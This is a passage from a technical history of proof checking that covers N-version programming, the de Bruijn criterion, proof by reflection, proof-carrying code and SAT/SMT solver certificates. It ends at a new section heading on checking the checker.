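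E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1% of inputs are also hard for method B, which fails on each of them with probability 0.1, but they are not all the same inputs that are hard for A. If half of them are hard for both methods, the chance of a joint failure falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005. A partial difference between the methods therefore helps, but they do better than independence only if they share fewer than one in a hundred of their hard inputs.

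There is little evidence that real methods differ this much. Littlewood and Miller found that the correlation was positive in the Knight–Leveson data and negative in an experiment with planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. Also, if method B's programs fail too often, a program written by method A would be better paired with another A program than with a B program.

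Automath's second checker, unlike the first, did not use names for bound variables, so it could not confuse them. Wiedijk revised his checker so that it would accept the Landau text, and each revision made it more like the old checkers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

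For a long time, only a few safety-critical systems used N-version programming because it was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models can write extra versions cheaply, though versions from similar models may well contain similar mistakes.

### Errors that a generator searches for

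Both models average over inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor, where emergencies are not selected to defeat the safety system, but less so for a proof generator that submits candidates until one passes every checker.

In the example with two versions, both checkers accept the same invalid candidate one time in 10,000. After 10,000 invalid candidates, chosen at random, the chance that at least one has passed both is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Real checkers should be far more reliable, but a computer can try far more candidates, and it doesn't have to choose them at random. If it receives each checker's answer separately, it can look for a candidate that passes the first and then alter it until the second accepts it too. Even if nobody intends to deceive, a generator that keeps whatever the checkers accept will keep any invalid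 candidate that passes both.

Given two checkers, let F₁ be the set of invalid proofs that the first accepts and F₂ the set that the second accepts. If inputs are random, the risk is the probability that an input falls in both sets, but if a generator searches for proofs, the risk depends on whether the sets share a member and how hard it is to find. A single shared member may be enough to prove any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction in the logics that proof assistants normally use, and a generator that gets one contradiction accepted can extend that proof.

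Another fault from Knight and Leveson's experiment shows how much the two risks can differ. Four of the programmers compared angles by comparing their cosines. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision two slightly different angles can appear to have the same cosine. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs in a million. Someone who wanted two of the programs to fail would need only one of those eight inputs, and could use it repeatedly.

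Two checkers can also accept the same invalid step because of different bugs. One might mishandle variable names and the other very large numbers, so a step that involves both could get past both checkers. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture combined two different bugs. Checkers whose code looks unrelated, and which almost never fail together on ordinary proofs, can therefore still accept the same carefully built false proof.

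Random testing is a poor way to rule this out. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in 1,000 runs, and ten times as many for once in 10,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates must be extremely low. It is even harder to rule out that a search will find a false proof the checker accepts, since millions of random tests can succeed without including that proof.

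Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular versions may still have no failures in common, even if versions from the same population usually do. If F₁ and F₂ do not overlap, no generator can get an invalid proof past both checkers, however long it searches. Testing usually cannot establish that there is no overlap, but developers can make one less likely. Knight and Leveson recommend following hardware designers, who look for ways that redundant parts could fail together and change the design to remove them. For proof checkers, that would mean making the second one handle error-prone tasks, such as variable binding, differently from the first, and then trying to build invalid proofs that pass both.

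## How the criterion got its name and what it leaves to computation (1990s–2005)

The phrase "de Bruijn criterion" first appears in a datable text about thirty years after de Bruijn had the idea. On 15 January 1998 the Dutch logician Henk Barendregt posted a message titled *computational fom* to FOM, a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Barendregt (1998) argued that a foundation should not only let people derive theorems in principle but also make it practical to write proofs out in full for a computer to check. This requires a simple program that can decide whether a given proof p establishes a statement A from a list of assumptions Γ, and he called this requirement the de Bruijn criterion. He wrote that people would not trust a ten-megabyte program but could check a small one by hand.

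The name may be older, since Barendregt used it without claiming to have coined it. For background he referred readers to his 1997 article *The Impact of the Lambda Calculus in Logic and Computer Science*. That article and his 1996 chapter *The Quest for Correctness* are the obvious places to look for an earlier use.

The logician Stephen Simpson replied in *Barendregt's ideas on "computational f.o.m."* (1998) that he could not tell what p meant in the definition. He wondered whether it was a limit on the proof's length in bytes, but it was the proof itself. Simpson also asked why set theory, the usual foundation, could not meet the criterion once somebody added definitions and recursive functions on the whole numbers. Barendregt (1998), in *Simpson's question*, answered that this was not enough, because proofs also need computations on lists, trees and other data. So in the message that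 named the criterion, Barendregt also asked for the checker to compute, which makes it harder to keep small.

In 1998 the de Bruijn criterion described a formal system whose proofs are simple to check, but by 2005 it described a proof assistant that lets outsiders check its proofs. The survey *QED at Large* (2020), by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, cites *Autarkic computations in formal proofs* (2002), by Barendregt and Erik Barendsen, and a 2005 paper by Barendregt and Wiedijk for the criterion. On type theory, the 2005 paper cites a 2001 handbook chapter on proof assistants by Geuvers and Barendregt.

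### Pollack's two questions

Six months before Barendregt's message, the computer scientist Robert Pollack had published a detailed case for small independent checkers. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines that someone hands over computer files said to contain a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is too long to read. To decide whether to believe it, he asks whether the files contain a derivation in the stated logic, and whether the statement they derive means Fermat's Last Theorem.

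A machine can check the derivation, but then the reader has to trust the machine. Pollack proposes that the proof assistant write out the complete derivation, including everything the tactics did. The reader then runs a simple checker on it and studies the checker's code instead of the proof.

This only helps if the checker is shorter than the proofs. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, co-author of the Boyer–Moore prover, that before the system proved Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the program was longer than the proofs, so anyone who wanted to believe all its results would have done better to read the proofs.

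Pollack also explains why several proof checkers are better than several programs that each work on the original problem. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any map, and its known proofs rely on a computer to test a large number of cases. *More on conclusiveness of proofs*, another of his messages to the FOM list, points out that every program written to test those cases must handle the technicalities of map colouring. A checker for a logic with few rules and simple conditions has much less to get wrong. In terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, it should have fewer hard inputs on which separately written versions might fail together.

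Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that a theorem becomes credible gradually, as mathematicians discuss and use it, whereas people can only accept a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack agrees about theorems but thinks independent checking gives machine-checked proofs a social process of their own, in which colleagues can write further checkers and experts can referee those checkers. For the same reason, he rejects a proposal to attach a cryptographic seal showing that some tool has already checked a theorem, and argues that a checker should accept a theorem only after checking a proof of it.

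No machine can check whether a formal statement means what people intend, because the intended meaning is an idea in their heads. The reader has to study the final statement, any unproved assumptions, and every definition on which the statement directly or indirectly depends. The reader can skip lemmas and definitions that appear only inside the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that leaves little more than whole numbers, addition, multiplication and powers. Pollack thinks the reading is no harder than for an ordinary theorem, but he is probably too optimistic about theorems with long chains of definitions, where a misleading definition is easy to miss.

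The reader also depends on software to display the statement, because the checker works on a data structure while a person reads text. Pollack therefore wants every system to have an official syntax simple enough that a reader can be sure how the text matches the data structure. He notes that discussions of LCF-style systems often treat the kernel as the only critical part and overlook the display software.

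Pollack hoped that believing a formal proof could be just like believing a proof in a journal, and he concedes that he did not quite succeed. Running a checker requires trust in hardware, and therefore in physics. Someone could formally verify the hardware and compiler, but that proof would be too long to read and would itself need a checker. In practice he worries less about this, because a reader can run the same checker on unrelated machines, and he does not believe they would all make the same mistake. A bug in the checker would be present on every machine, so he wants people to read its code.

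### A proof that 2 + 2 = 4

Pollack's approach needs a complete derivation, and computation can make derivations very long. Suppose a logic builds the whole numbers from 0 and a function S that adds one, so that 2 is S(S(0)) and 4 is S(S(S(S(0)))). Two equations define addition:

- a + 0 = a
- a + S(b) = S(a + b)

If the checker can only match rules, a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 takes seven lines.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
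|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)) | second equation |
| 2 | 2 + S(0) = S(2 + 0) | second equation |
| 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | first equation |
| 4 | S(2 + 0) = S(2) | apply S to both sides of line 3 |
| 5 | 2 + S(0) = S(2) | combine lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2)) | apply S to both sides of line 5 |
| 7 | 2 + S(S(0)) = S(S(2)) | combine lines 1 and 6 |

Adding a number n in this way takes 3n + 1 lines, so a proof of 1000 + 1000 = 2000 would need 3,001.

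The Poincaré principle makes these lines unnecessary by letting a checker treat two expressions as the same if computing them gives the same result. In Barendregt's example, a proof of A(2 + 2) is also a proof of A(4), for any predicate A. Type theories usually have a basic proof, refl, that any object equals itself. So refl 4 proves 4 = 4, and a checker with the Poincaré principle also accepts it as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. To do so, it computes 2 + 2 in three steps: S(2 + S(0)), then S(S(2 + 0)), then S(S(2)), which is 4. For 1000 + 1000 = 2000, the checker performs 1,001 such steps, but the proof is still a single use of refl.

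The code that does the computing now belongs to the trusted base. Suppose a bug makes it compute a + 0 as 0. If the code is in the generator and writes out the long proof, line 3 reads 2 + 0 = 0, and the checker rejects the line because it matches neither equation. If the code is in the checker, it computes 2 + 2 as S(S(0)), and the checker accepts refl 2 as a proof that 2 + 2 = 2.

Barendregt acknowledged in 1998 that running recursive functions makes a checker "a little more complicated" to inspect, because the inspector has to be convinced that it runs them properly. He treated computing power as a separate design choice from the strength of the logic. De Bruijn combined a strong logic with weak computation, in which the checker applied functions and unfolded definitions. The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf added recursive functions to the computation but used a weaker logic. Coq is strong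 in both logic and computation.

Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that the principle makes it harder to keep the checker simple. They defend it by arguing that the basic steps of computation are simple, and they print a complete model of computation with only two rules. This is a good defence of an evaluator that follows such rules literally. But literal evaluators are slow, and the argument does not cover the code that programmers add to speed them up.

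Without the Poincaré principle, a system can work through the long derivation and discard each step after checking it, as LCF systems do. Barendregt and Wiedijk call such proofs "ephemeral" and stored ones "petrified". The principle is most useful for stored proofs, because it lets the file leave out the record of every computation.

Pollack describes a compromise in which a proof assistant that finds two expressions equal records its steps, so that a second checker can follow them without having to find its own. This keeps the checker simple, but the records may be too large to be practical. Pollack also warns that computation is not always the shorter way to prove an equation. The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could compute ack(100), yet ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 follows immediately from the theorem that n − n = 0 for every n.

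### Proof by reflection

If a checker can compute, users can replace whole arguments with programs. In this method, called proof by reflection, the user writes a program in the logic's own language, proves once that its answers are correct, and then runs it in the checker.

For example, multiplying 83 by 97 showed that 8051 is composite but not that 83 is prime. To prove that, define a function test(n). It returns false if n is less than 2. Otherwise it divides n by every whole number d, starting from 2, for which d² ≤ n, and returns true if none of them divides n exactly. Next, prove a theorem called sound: for every n, if test(n) = true, then n is prime. This takes some work, because the proof must explain why there is no need to try larger divisors. But it covers all numbers at once, and the proof that 83 is prime is then just

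sound 83 (refl true).

The theorem requires a proof of test(83) = true, and the term supplies refl true, which proves true = true. To check that these are the same statement, the kernel runs test(83). It tries dividing 83 by each of the eight numbers from 2 to 9, finds that none divides it evenly, and accepts the proof. The same short term, with a different number in it, proves that 97 is prime.

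The function `test` does not have to be trusted. If its author writes d² < n by mistake, `test(49)` returns true, because the function never tries 7. The theorem `sound` is then false, and the author will get stuck trying to prove it. This proof does not protect against errors in the kernel's evaluator. If the evaluator divides incorrectly and `test(49)` returns true, the kernel will accept a proof that 49 is prime, even though `test` and `sound` are both correct.

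Reflection therefore requires the kernel to run any function users can define in the logic, and to run it fast enough for serious calculations. The function also has to finish, or the kernel never gives an answer. Some systems, such as Lean, let users rely on compiled code for more speed, which adds the compiler to the trusted base.

In 1997 Pollack suggested using this method for the four-colour theorem. One would prove that a program tests certain properties correctly, prove that every map is four-colourable if a particular finite collection passes the test, and then run the program on that collection. According to Barendregt and Wiedijk, a 1996 version of the proof has 633 configurations to test, involving millions of cases. In 2005 they listed the theorem among those formalised in Coq.

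Paulson's remedy, a legible proof, helps less with such work. In a 2016 discussion on the Isabelle proof assistant's mailing list, Mark Adams said that readable scripts help little with highly automated steps. His example was Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres, and especially its treatment of inequalities.

"Reflection" can also mean adding a rule to the logic itself, so that a system can prove facts about its own proofs and then use those facts as shortcuts. Some researchers proposed this, but Pollack objects that the extra rule distorts the logic and makes it much harder to believe. The proof about 83 needs a kernel that can compute, but it doesn't need this extra rule.

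### How much a checker should compute

The mathematician Andrej Bauer thinks most kernels compute too little. In *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps*, his 2016 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, he calls it a design error to encode a computation as a chain of equations, as the seven-line proof of 2 + 2 = 4 does. He argues that we should check a computation by running it again rather than by examining somebody else's record of it. He asks why people who do not trust their computer to compute correctly would trust it to verify proofs. He wants kernels to run arbitrary programs that users write in the ordinary way.

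Bauer considers three things that could go wrong. The kernel might run a program incorrectly, but users already have to trust the kernel, the compiler and the processor. A program might corrupt the kernel, but language designers know how to prove that programs in a language cannot do this. Or the program might compute the wrong thing. Often this is harmless because the kernel checks the result afterwards, and where it isn't, the user can prove the program correct.

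A commenter named Neel answered "Certainly not!" to allowing general computation in the trusted kernel. If the kernel runs only computations that are sure to end, it can always decide whether a proof is valid. Neel argued that such guarantees also make it easier to specify the conveniences around the kernel, including how they should handle incomplete or wrong proofs. Bauer still said it did not matter whether the kernel's programs always finish. Elsewhere in the discussion, he gave an example program that starts from a trillion, repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. Whether such a program finishes from every starting number is the open question of the Collatz conjecture, so a checker that accepts programs of this kind is not guaranteed to give an answer.

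Dan Ghica found an exception to Bauer's claim that checking a computation means running it again. If a program makes arbitrary choices, a second run may produce a different result, so a checker needs a record of the choices to confirm that the program can produce a particular result. Bauer agreed and withdrew the claim in that form.

The case for a minimal checker depends on who has to trust it. Appel and colleagues consider a recipient who does not trust the proof's supplier, so a bug in the checker can become a security hole. They conclude that it must be small, simple and readable. Pollack applies a similar standard to the logic, which the reader also has to understand. He counted 108 rules in the logic of Nuprl, a proof assistant from the 1980s, and several pages of conditions in ordinary prose. He suggested that a description this complicated might not count as formal.

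Much of what Bauer wants would require no extra trust. If a program fills in a missing part of a proof and the kernel then checks the completed proof, the program is just another generator. The disagreement is about results that the kernel computes and nobody checks again, as in proof by reflection. Bauer is right that these need the same kind of trust as the rest of the kernel, but they need more of it. Millions of people rely on a processor's addition every day, whereas far fewer use any one kernel's evaluator. Anyone who wants a second checker also has to write a second evaluator, and if long or unusual computations are hard for both evaluators, they may fail on the same ones.

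### Which systems the surveys count

Surveys of proof assistants have treated the criterion as a property that a system either has or lacks. For *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods*, Nawaz, Malik and colleagues (2019) asked developers and active researchers whether their systems satisfied the criterion and the Poincaré principle. They received replies for 16 provers and investigated another 27 through databases and articles. A developer's yes is hard to interpret without knowing whether the developer meant a small kernel or a separate checker.

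Ringer and colleagues use the criterion to decide which systems their survey covers. They take it to require that an assistant produce proof objects that a small kernel can verify, and they name Coq, Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light and Agda as examples. They leave out Dafny, ACL2 and Z3 except where work on those tools carries over. The criterion may not be the reason in every case, since the survey is about interactive assistants and Z3, for example, is an automatic solver.

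The list looks less uniform if the criterion is read as requiring a separate checker. In the 2016 discussion on the Isabelle mailing list, Pollack asked which systems had a stand-alone program to check their proofs. The table compares his remarks with the survey.

| System | Ringer and colleagues, 2020 | Pollack on stand-alone checkers, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Coq | meets the criterion | coqchk |
| HOL Light | meets the criterion | HOL Zero, for some systems in the HOL family |
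| Isabelle/HOL | meets the criterion | names none and asks what exists |
| Agda | meets the criterion | not mentioned |
| ACL2, Dafny, Z3 | outside the survey's main scope | not mentioned |

Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light are LCF systems, so their kernels carry out each proof and then discard it unless someone records it. Without such a record, the two systems fit the survey's definition only if a discarded proof counts as a proof object.

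Even among systems that store proofs, the Poincaré principle affects how small the separate checking program can be. A Coq proof object can omit its computations, so any program that checks it must contain an evaluator for Coq's functions. A recorded HOL Light proof includes every inference, so the file may be enormous for a large calculation, but the program that checks it needs little more than the rules of the logic.

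## Certificates from compilers, algorithms and solvers (1989–2020s)

A recorded HOL Light proof is long so that the program that checks it can be short. Researchers outside proof assistants have made similar trade-offs since at least 1989, when Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan published *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) traces the checking of solvers' results back to that paper. Blum and Kannan wanted a second program to test each answer as it came out, rather than a proof that the first program was correct for all inputs. This checker may run the first program on other inputs and compare the results. It may be wrong, but only with a small probability, which the user can reduce by running more tests.

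A checker of this kind receives only the program's answers. A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by returning a certificate with each answer.

### An odd cycle

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges. It is bipartite if one can colour every point red or blue so that each edge joins a red point to a blue one. Take the points 1 to 6 and the edges 1–2, 1–5, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 3–6. An algorithm might colour point 1 red, its neighbours 2 and 5 blue, and their neighbours 3 and 4 red. The edge 3–4 then joins two red points. An ordinary program would just return "not bipartite". A certifying algorithm also traces the colouring back from 3 and from 4 to point 1, and returns the cycle 1–2–3–4–5–1.

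The checker confirms that each of the five steps is an edge of the graph, that the cycle ends where it began, and that the number of steps is odd. If the graph were bipartite, the colour would change at every step, so after five steps point 1 would need both colours. If the graph is bipartite, the algorithm returns the colouring instead, and the checker examines each edge once.

The checker relies on the theorem that no graph with an odd cycle is bipartite. Its proof takes one sentence, but every kind of certificate needs a theorem connecting what the checker tests with what the user wants to know. If the theorem is false, or the checker omits one of its conditions, the checker can accept a wrong answer.

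### Proof-carrying code

In the later 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to programs that a computer receives from strangers. Their method, proof-carrying code, has five steps:

1. The host, the computer that will run the code, sets a safety policy. For example, the code may read only the 100 memory cells that start at address b.
2. The producer compiles the program and constructs a proof that it obeys the policy. If the program reads cell b + i, the proof must show that i is between 0 and 99 whenever execution reaches that instruction, perhaps because an earlier test ends the loop when i reaches 100.
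3. The producer sends the machine code and the proof together.
4. The host works out from the code which formula the proof has to establish, and checks the proof.
5. If the proof passes, the host runs the code without having to test each memory access as it happens.

The host does not have to trust the producer or the compiler. If someone alters the code in transit, the original proof will usually fail the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy.

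The host must still trust its rules for reasoning about machine code. In the first systems, these included typing rules for the source language, such as what a program may do with a pointer to an array. Andrew Appel of Princeton objected that the designers had assumed these rules without proof. If one was wrong, the host could check a proof correctly and still run unsafe code. In Appel's version, the host starts from a general logic, arithmetic and a description of the processor, and the producer must prove any typing rules as lemmas.

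Appel and colleagues then tried to build the smallest useful checker of this kind, and reported in 2002 that its trusted base had fewer than 2,700 lines. The 2003 version of their paper lists them. Under their safety policy, a program for the Sparc processor must never execute an illegal instruction and must never read or write outside a given range of memory. They describe each instruction as a relation between the machine's states before and after it. A forbidden action has no state after it, so a program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state.

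| Part of the trusted base | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Description of the Sparc's instructions | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Parser | 428 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms | 167 |
| Rest of the C program | 208 |
| Total | 2,668 |

For comparison, Appel and colleagues give 36,000 lines for SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying system for Java, and 50,000 to 200,000 for ordinary Java systems. They cite a finding that the first web browsers to run Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate SpecialJ would have about twelve such bugs and the Princeton checker about one, though they admit that counting lines is a crude measure.

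Rival designs left out parts of each proof and had the checker reconstruct them. The Princeton group accepted longer proofs to avoid this, but they did add two things to the checker. One was a parser, without which the 1,865 lines of definitions would have been a graph of 22,270 nodes that nobody could read. The other was 55 lines of code for 32-bit arithmetic, without which they would have needed millions of axioms.

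About 70% of the trusted lines describe the logic, the processor and the policy. Appel's objection therefore led to trusting a description of the Sparc instead of typing rules. People can at least compare that description with the processor's manual, but if it gets an instruction wrong, the checker will accept proofs that may not hold for the real processor.

### How a solver certifies that there is no solution

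A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are either true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true. Engineers use these solvers to look for faults in hardware and software, where "no solution" often means "no fault". Anyone can check a solution by substituting its values into the formula, but when the solver reports that there is none, the user has nothing to inspect.

A triangle is an odd cycle, so two colours are not enough to give the corners at the ends of every edge different colours. To give this problem to a SAT solver, let a, b and c mean that the first, second and third corners, respectively, are red. Each edge produces two clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold (∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not").

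| Edge | Not both blue | Not both red |
|---|---|---|
| First–second | (1) a ∨ b | (2) ¬a ∨ ¬b |
| First–third | (3) a ∨ c | (4) ¬a ∨ ¬c |
| Second–third | (5) b ∨ c | (6) ¬b ∨ ¬c |

The refutation uses unit propagation, the rule that if all the alternatives in a clause but one are false, the remaining one must be true. The refutation adds two clauses.

- Clause 7 is a. To check it, assume ¬a. Clause 1 then forces b, clause 3 forces c, and clause 6 is false. So a must be true in any solution.
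- Clause 8 is the empty clause, which has no alternatives and can never hold. Clause 7 gives a, clause 2 forces ¬b, clause 4 forces ¬c, and clause 5 is false. So there is no solution.

In the LRAT format, which Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced, these steps take two lines, with 1, 2 and 3 standing for a, b and c:

```
7 1 0 1 3 6 0
8 0 7 2 4 5 0
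```

Each line gives the new clause's number, the clause itself up to the first 0, and then the hints, which list the clauses to use in order. DRAT, the older format that SAT competitions required at the time, leaves out the hints. The same refutation in DRAT is just the lines `1 0` and `0`, so the checker has to find clauses 1, 3 and 6 itself.

Searching is easy with six clauses but not with millions, because a single step may require thousands of propagations. Fast DRAT checkers avoid scanning the whole formula each time by using complex pointer structures, which make the code hard to verify. An LRAT checker only looks up the clauses listed in each proof step. Both formats also let a proof delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves memory.

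Both formats also let a solver add a clause that does not follow from the others, for example to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for "a and b". Such a step is acceptable in a refutation if it cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. The "RAT" in both names, short for "resolution asymmetric tautology", refers to a test for this. To add a clause C, the solver picks one of C's alternatives, l. For every existing clause D that contains ¬l, the checker joins the rest of D to C and uses unit propagation to test that the combined clause follows from the formula.

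*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) leaves it as an exercise to prove that this test works. If the old formula has a solution that makes C false, changing l from false to true makes C true. This can break only clauses that contain ¬l. For each such clause D, the combined clause was true before the change while everything in C was false, so something in D other than ¬l was true, and it still is.

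Hints make a checker very simple. Before LRAT, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp designed GRIT, a similar format without RAT steps, and published a complete checker for it in 25 lines of Python. Their faster C version checked refutations of 280 competition problems in 14 minutes, while drat-trim, the standard DRAT checker, took more than a day on the same problems.

That comparison leaves out the time a modified drat-trim took to produce the hints. For 260 of the problems, producing the hints and then running a formally verified checker took 2.8 times as long as running drat-trim alone. The hints therefore move the difficult work into a program that nobody has to trust, since a wrong hint only makes the final check fail, but they do not reduce the total work. The final check is simple enough that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues produced two LRAT checkers, one in Coq and one in the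 theorem prover ACL2, with proofs that any formula the checkers accept has no solution.

### Two hundred terabytes

A refutation can be far longer than the formula it refutes, and computer scientists do not expect every refutable formula to have a short one. The best-known large example concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains such a triple.

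Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved in 2016 that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided in this way, but those from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The formula resembles the one for the triangle. For the triple 3, 4, 5, one clause rules out putting all three numbers in the second part, and another rules out putting them all in the first. A 19-line C program generates the whole formula, so a reader can check by hand that the solver received the right problem.

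The division up to 7,824 takes a second to check. To show that none exists for 7,825, Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days. The refutation filled almost 200 terabytes in DRAT format, or 14 terabytes after compression. They released a 68-gigabyte certificate instead, which describes how to divide up the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the refutation in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check it in another 16,000. The reader has to run a solver again but doesn't have to trust it. The check must also establish that the million cases cover every possibility.

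Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp repeated the work with a checker that they had proved correct in Coq and then translated automatically into the programming language OCaml. Solving the cases again produced 175 terabytes of refutations, and adding hints increased this to 389 terabytes. The verified checker accepted all of it after 2,608 days of computing time, spread over many processors. It used at most 67 megabytes of memory, because it read the refutations piece by piece. They checked a new refutation of the same formula, not the original file, but either refutation is enough for the theorem. The result still depends on the 19-line program or an equivalent to generate the formula, since the checker does not verify that the formula correctly represents the problem about Pythagorean triples.

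### Seventy million steps about sorting

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the values on two wires and swaps them if they are out of order. In 1964 Robert Floyd found a network of 25 comparators that sorts any nine inputs. In 2014 Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved in *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* that 24 are not enough.

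There are more than 10³⁷ ways to arrange 24 comparators on nine wires, so their program builds networks one comparator at a time and discards most of them. It can discard network B if another network A of the same size is at least as good, meaning that after some renumbering of the wires, every output of A is also an output of B. To find such a renumbering, the program may have to try all 362,880 permutations of the wires, and most attempts fail. The search took more than ten years of processor time.

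The group cited the de Bruijn criterion and recorded each successful discard as a triple of A, B and the permutation. The log has about 70 million entries and fills 27 gigabytes. A separate Java program checked the log in just over six hours because it did not have to search.

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015) report in *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* that the Java checker never tested whether the permutations in the log were really permutations, a condition of the theorem it relied on. An entry that sent two wires to the same place could have made A look better than it was, and the checker might have let the program discard a network that led to a solution. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp formalised the theory in Coq and extracted a new checker that tests every permutation and ignores any entry that fails. They also found small gaps in the original written proofs.

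The new checker confirmed the results for up to eight inputs in about a day, but nine inputs would have taken an estimated 20 years because it searched the whole set of current networks for each entry in the log. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015), in *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof*, solved this partly by sorting the log entries into the order in which the checker generates the networks, so that it could remove all the discarded ones in a single pass. They also shortened chains, so that if A replaces B and B replaces C, the new log records directly that A replaces C. After these and other changes, the checker finished the nine-input case in about a week on one machine. The correctness theorem holds for any log, including a wrong one, so nobody had to verify the program that rearranged it.

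### What solvers could and could not certify in 2026

CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, can now write LRAT directly, which Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues had thought would slow solvers down too much. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp 2026) describes a verified LRAT checker that is as fast on a single processor core as the best unverified one and handles refutations of up to 4.6 gigabytes. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI models wrote all the code and proofs. Isabelle or Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, has checked the proofs, but no person has reviewed them.

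Philipp also found that three widely used checkers accept refutations of formulas that have solutions. lrat-check accepts an empty clause with no hints, and lrat-trim mishandles clauses that are always true. drat-trim reads numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so -010 means −8. The clauses x₈ and ¬x₁₀ can both be true, but if someone writes the second as -010, drat-trim reads it as ¬x₈ and finds a contradiction. Each claim comes with a small example that anyone can run, so readers can check it without trusting the AI-written proofs.

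Leading zeros serve no purpose in a solver's output, so the drat-trim bug is unlikely to have affected real results, but a generator that searches for weaknesses could exploit it. The checker from Coq also accepted a refutation for the Pythagorean triples theorem, so the theorem does not depend on drat-trim alone.

Certification is less complete for SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which handle formulas that also mention numbers, functions and data structures. An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with specialised procedures for each subject. Some of these procedures' steps have simple certificates. For example, to show that x + y ≤ 2, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1 cannot all hold, the procedure for linear arithmetic can give a multiplier for each inequality, here 1. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and gets 3 ≤ 2, which is false.

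But an SMT solver also rewrites the formula before it starts solving, and a full certificate has to justify every rewriting step. According to Philipp, the existing SMT checkers either skip some steps and are themselves unverified, or cover only some of a solver's rules and subjects. SMT certificates also cannot simply use the RAT rule, because it depends on changing one variable without affecting the others. That may be impossible if one variable stands for "x > 0" and another for "x < 0".

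A bug in the SMT solver cvc5 shows how an error can go unnoticed when an answer has no certificate. The company TBTL uses cvc5 to verify zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports that cvc5 found no solution to 2w₀ + w₁ = 4 modulo a very large prime, although w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0 satisfy the equation. The solver had assumed that w₀ and w₁ could each be only 0 or 1, which would make the left side at most 3, without checking that anything restricted them to those values. A correct checker would have rejected any certificate that relied on this assumption, because nothing justified it. TBTL's fix, which moved six lines of code, became part of cvc5 in February 2026.

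Philipp modified z3, another SMT solver, to produce certificates. Where z3 cannot justify a step, it writes a "hole", which always fails the check. He obtained complete certificates for all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 pieces of software. However, the software consisted of the checkers themselves and his own small examples, and he designed the certificate format around them, so the result is weak evidence about other software. His checkers do not certify queries about strings or arrays, or floating-point calculations with any rounding mode except the usual one.

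A valid certificate may be for the wrong problem. An SMT user can add an assumption temporarily and withdraw it later. Philipp found that a new solver, Sundance, ignored the withdrawals. It reported a contradiction that involved a withdrawn assumption, and his verified LRAT checker accepted the refutation, which was correct for the problem Sundance had solved. To prevent this, a checker has to read the user's original input instead of the solver's version.

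The same difficulty arises one stage earlier, when Verus translates a program into queries. Philipp validates the last part of that translation but has to trust the rest, where he knows of three bugs that let Verus verify a false claim about a program. In those cases, the query Verus sends to z3 has no solution, and his tools correctly certify that.

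## Checking the checker with second systems and correctness proofs (1996–2025)

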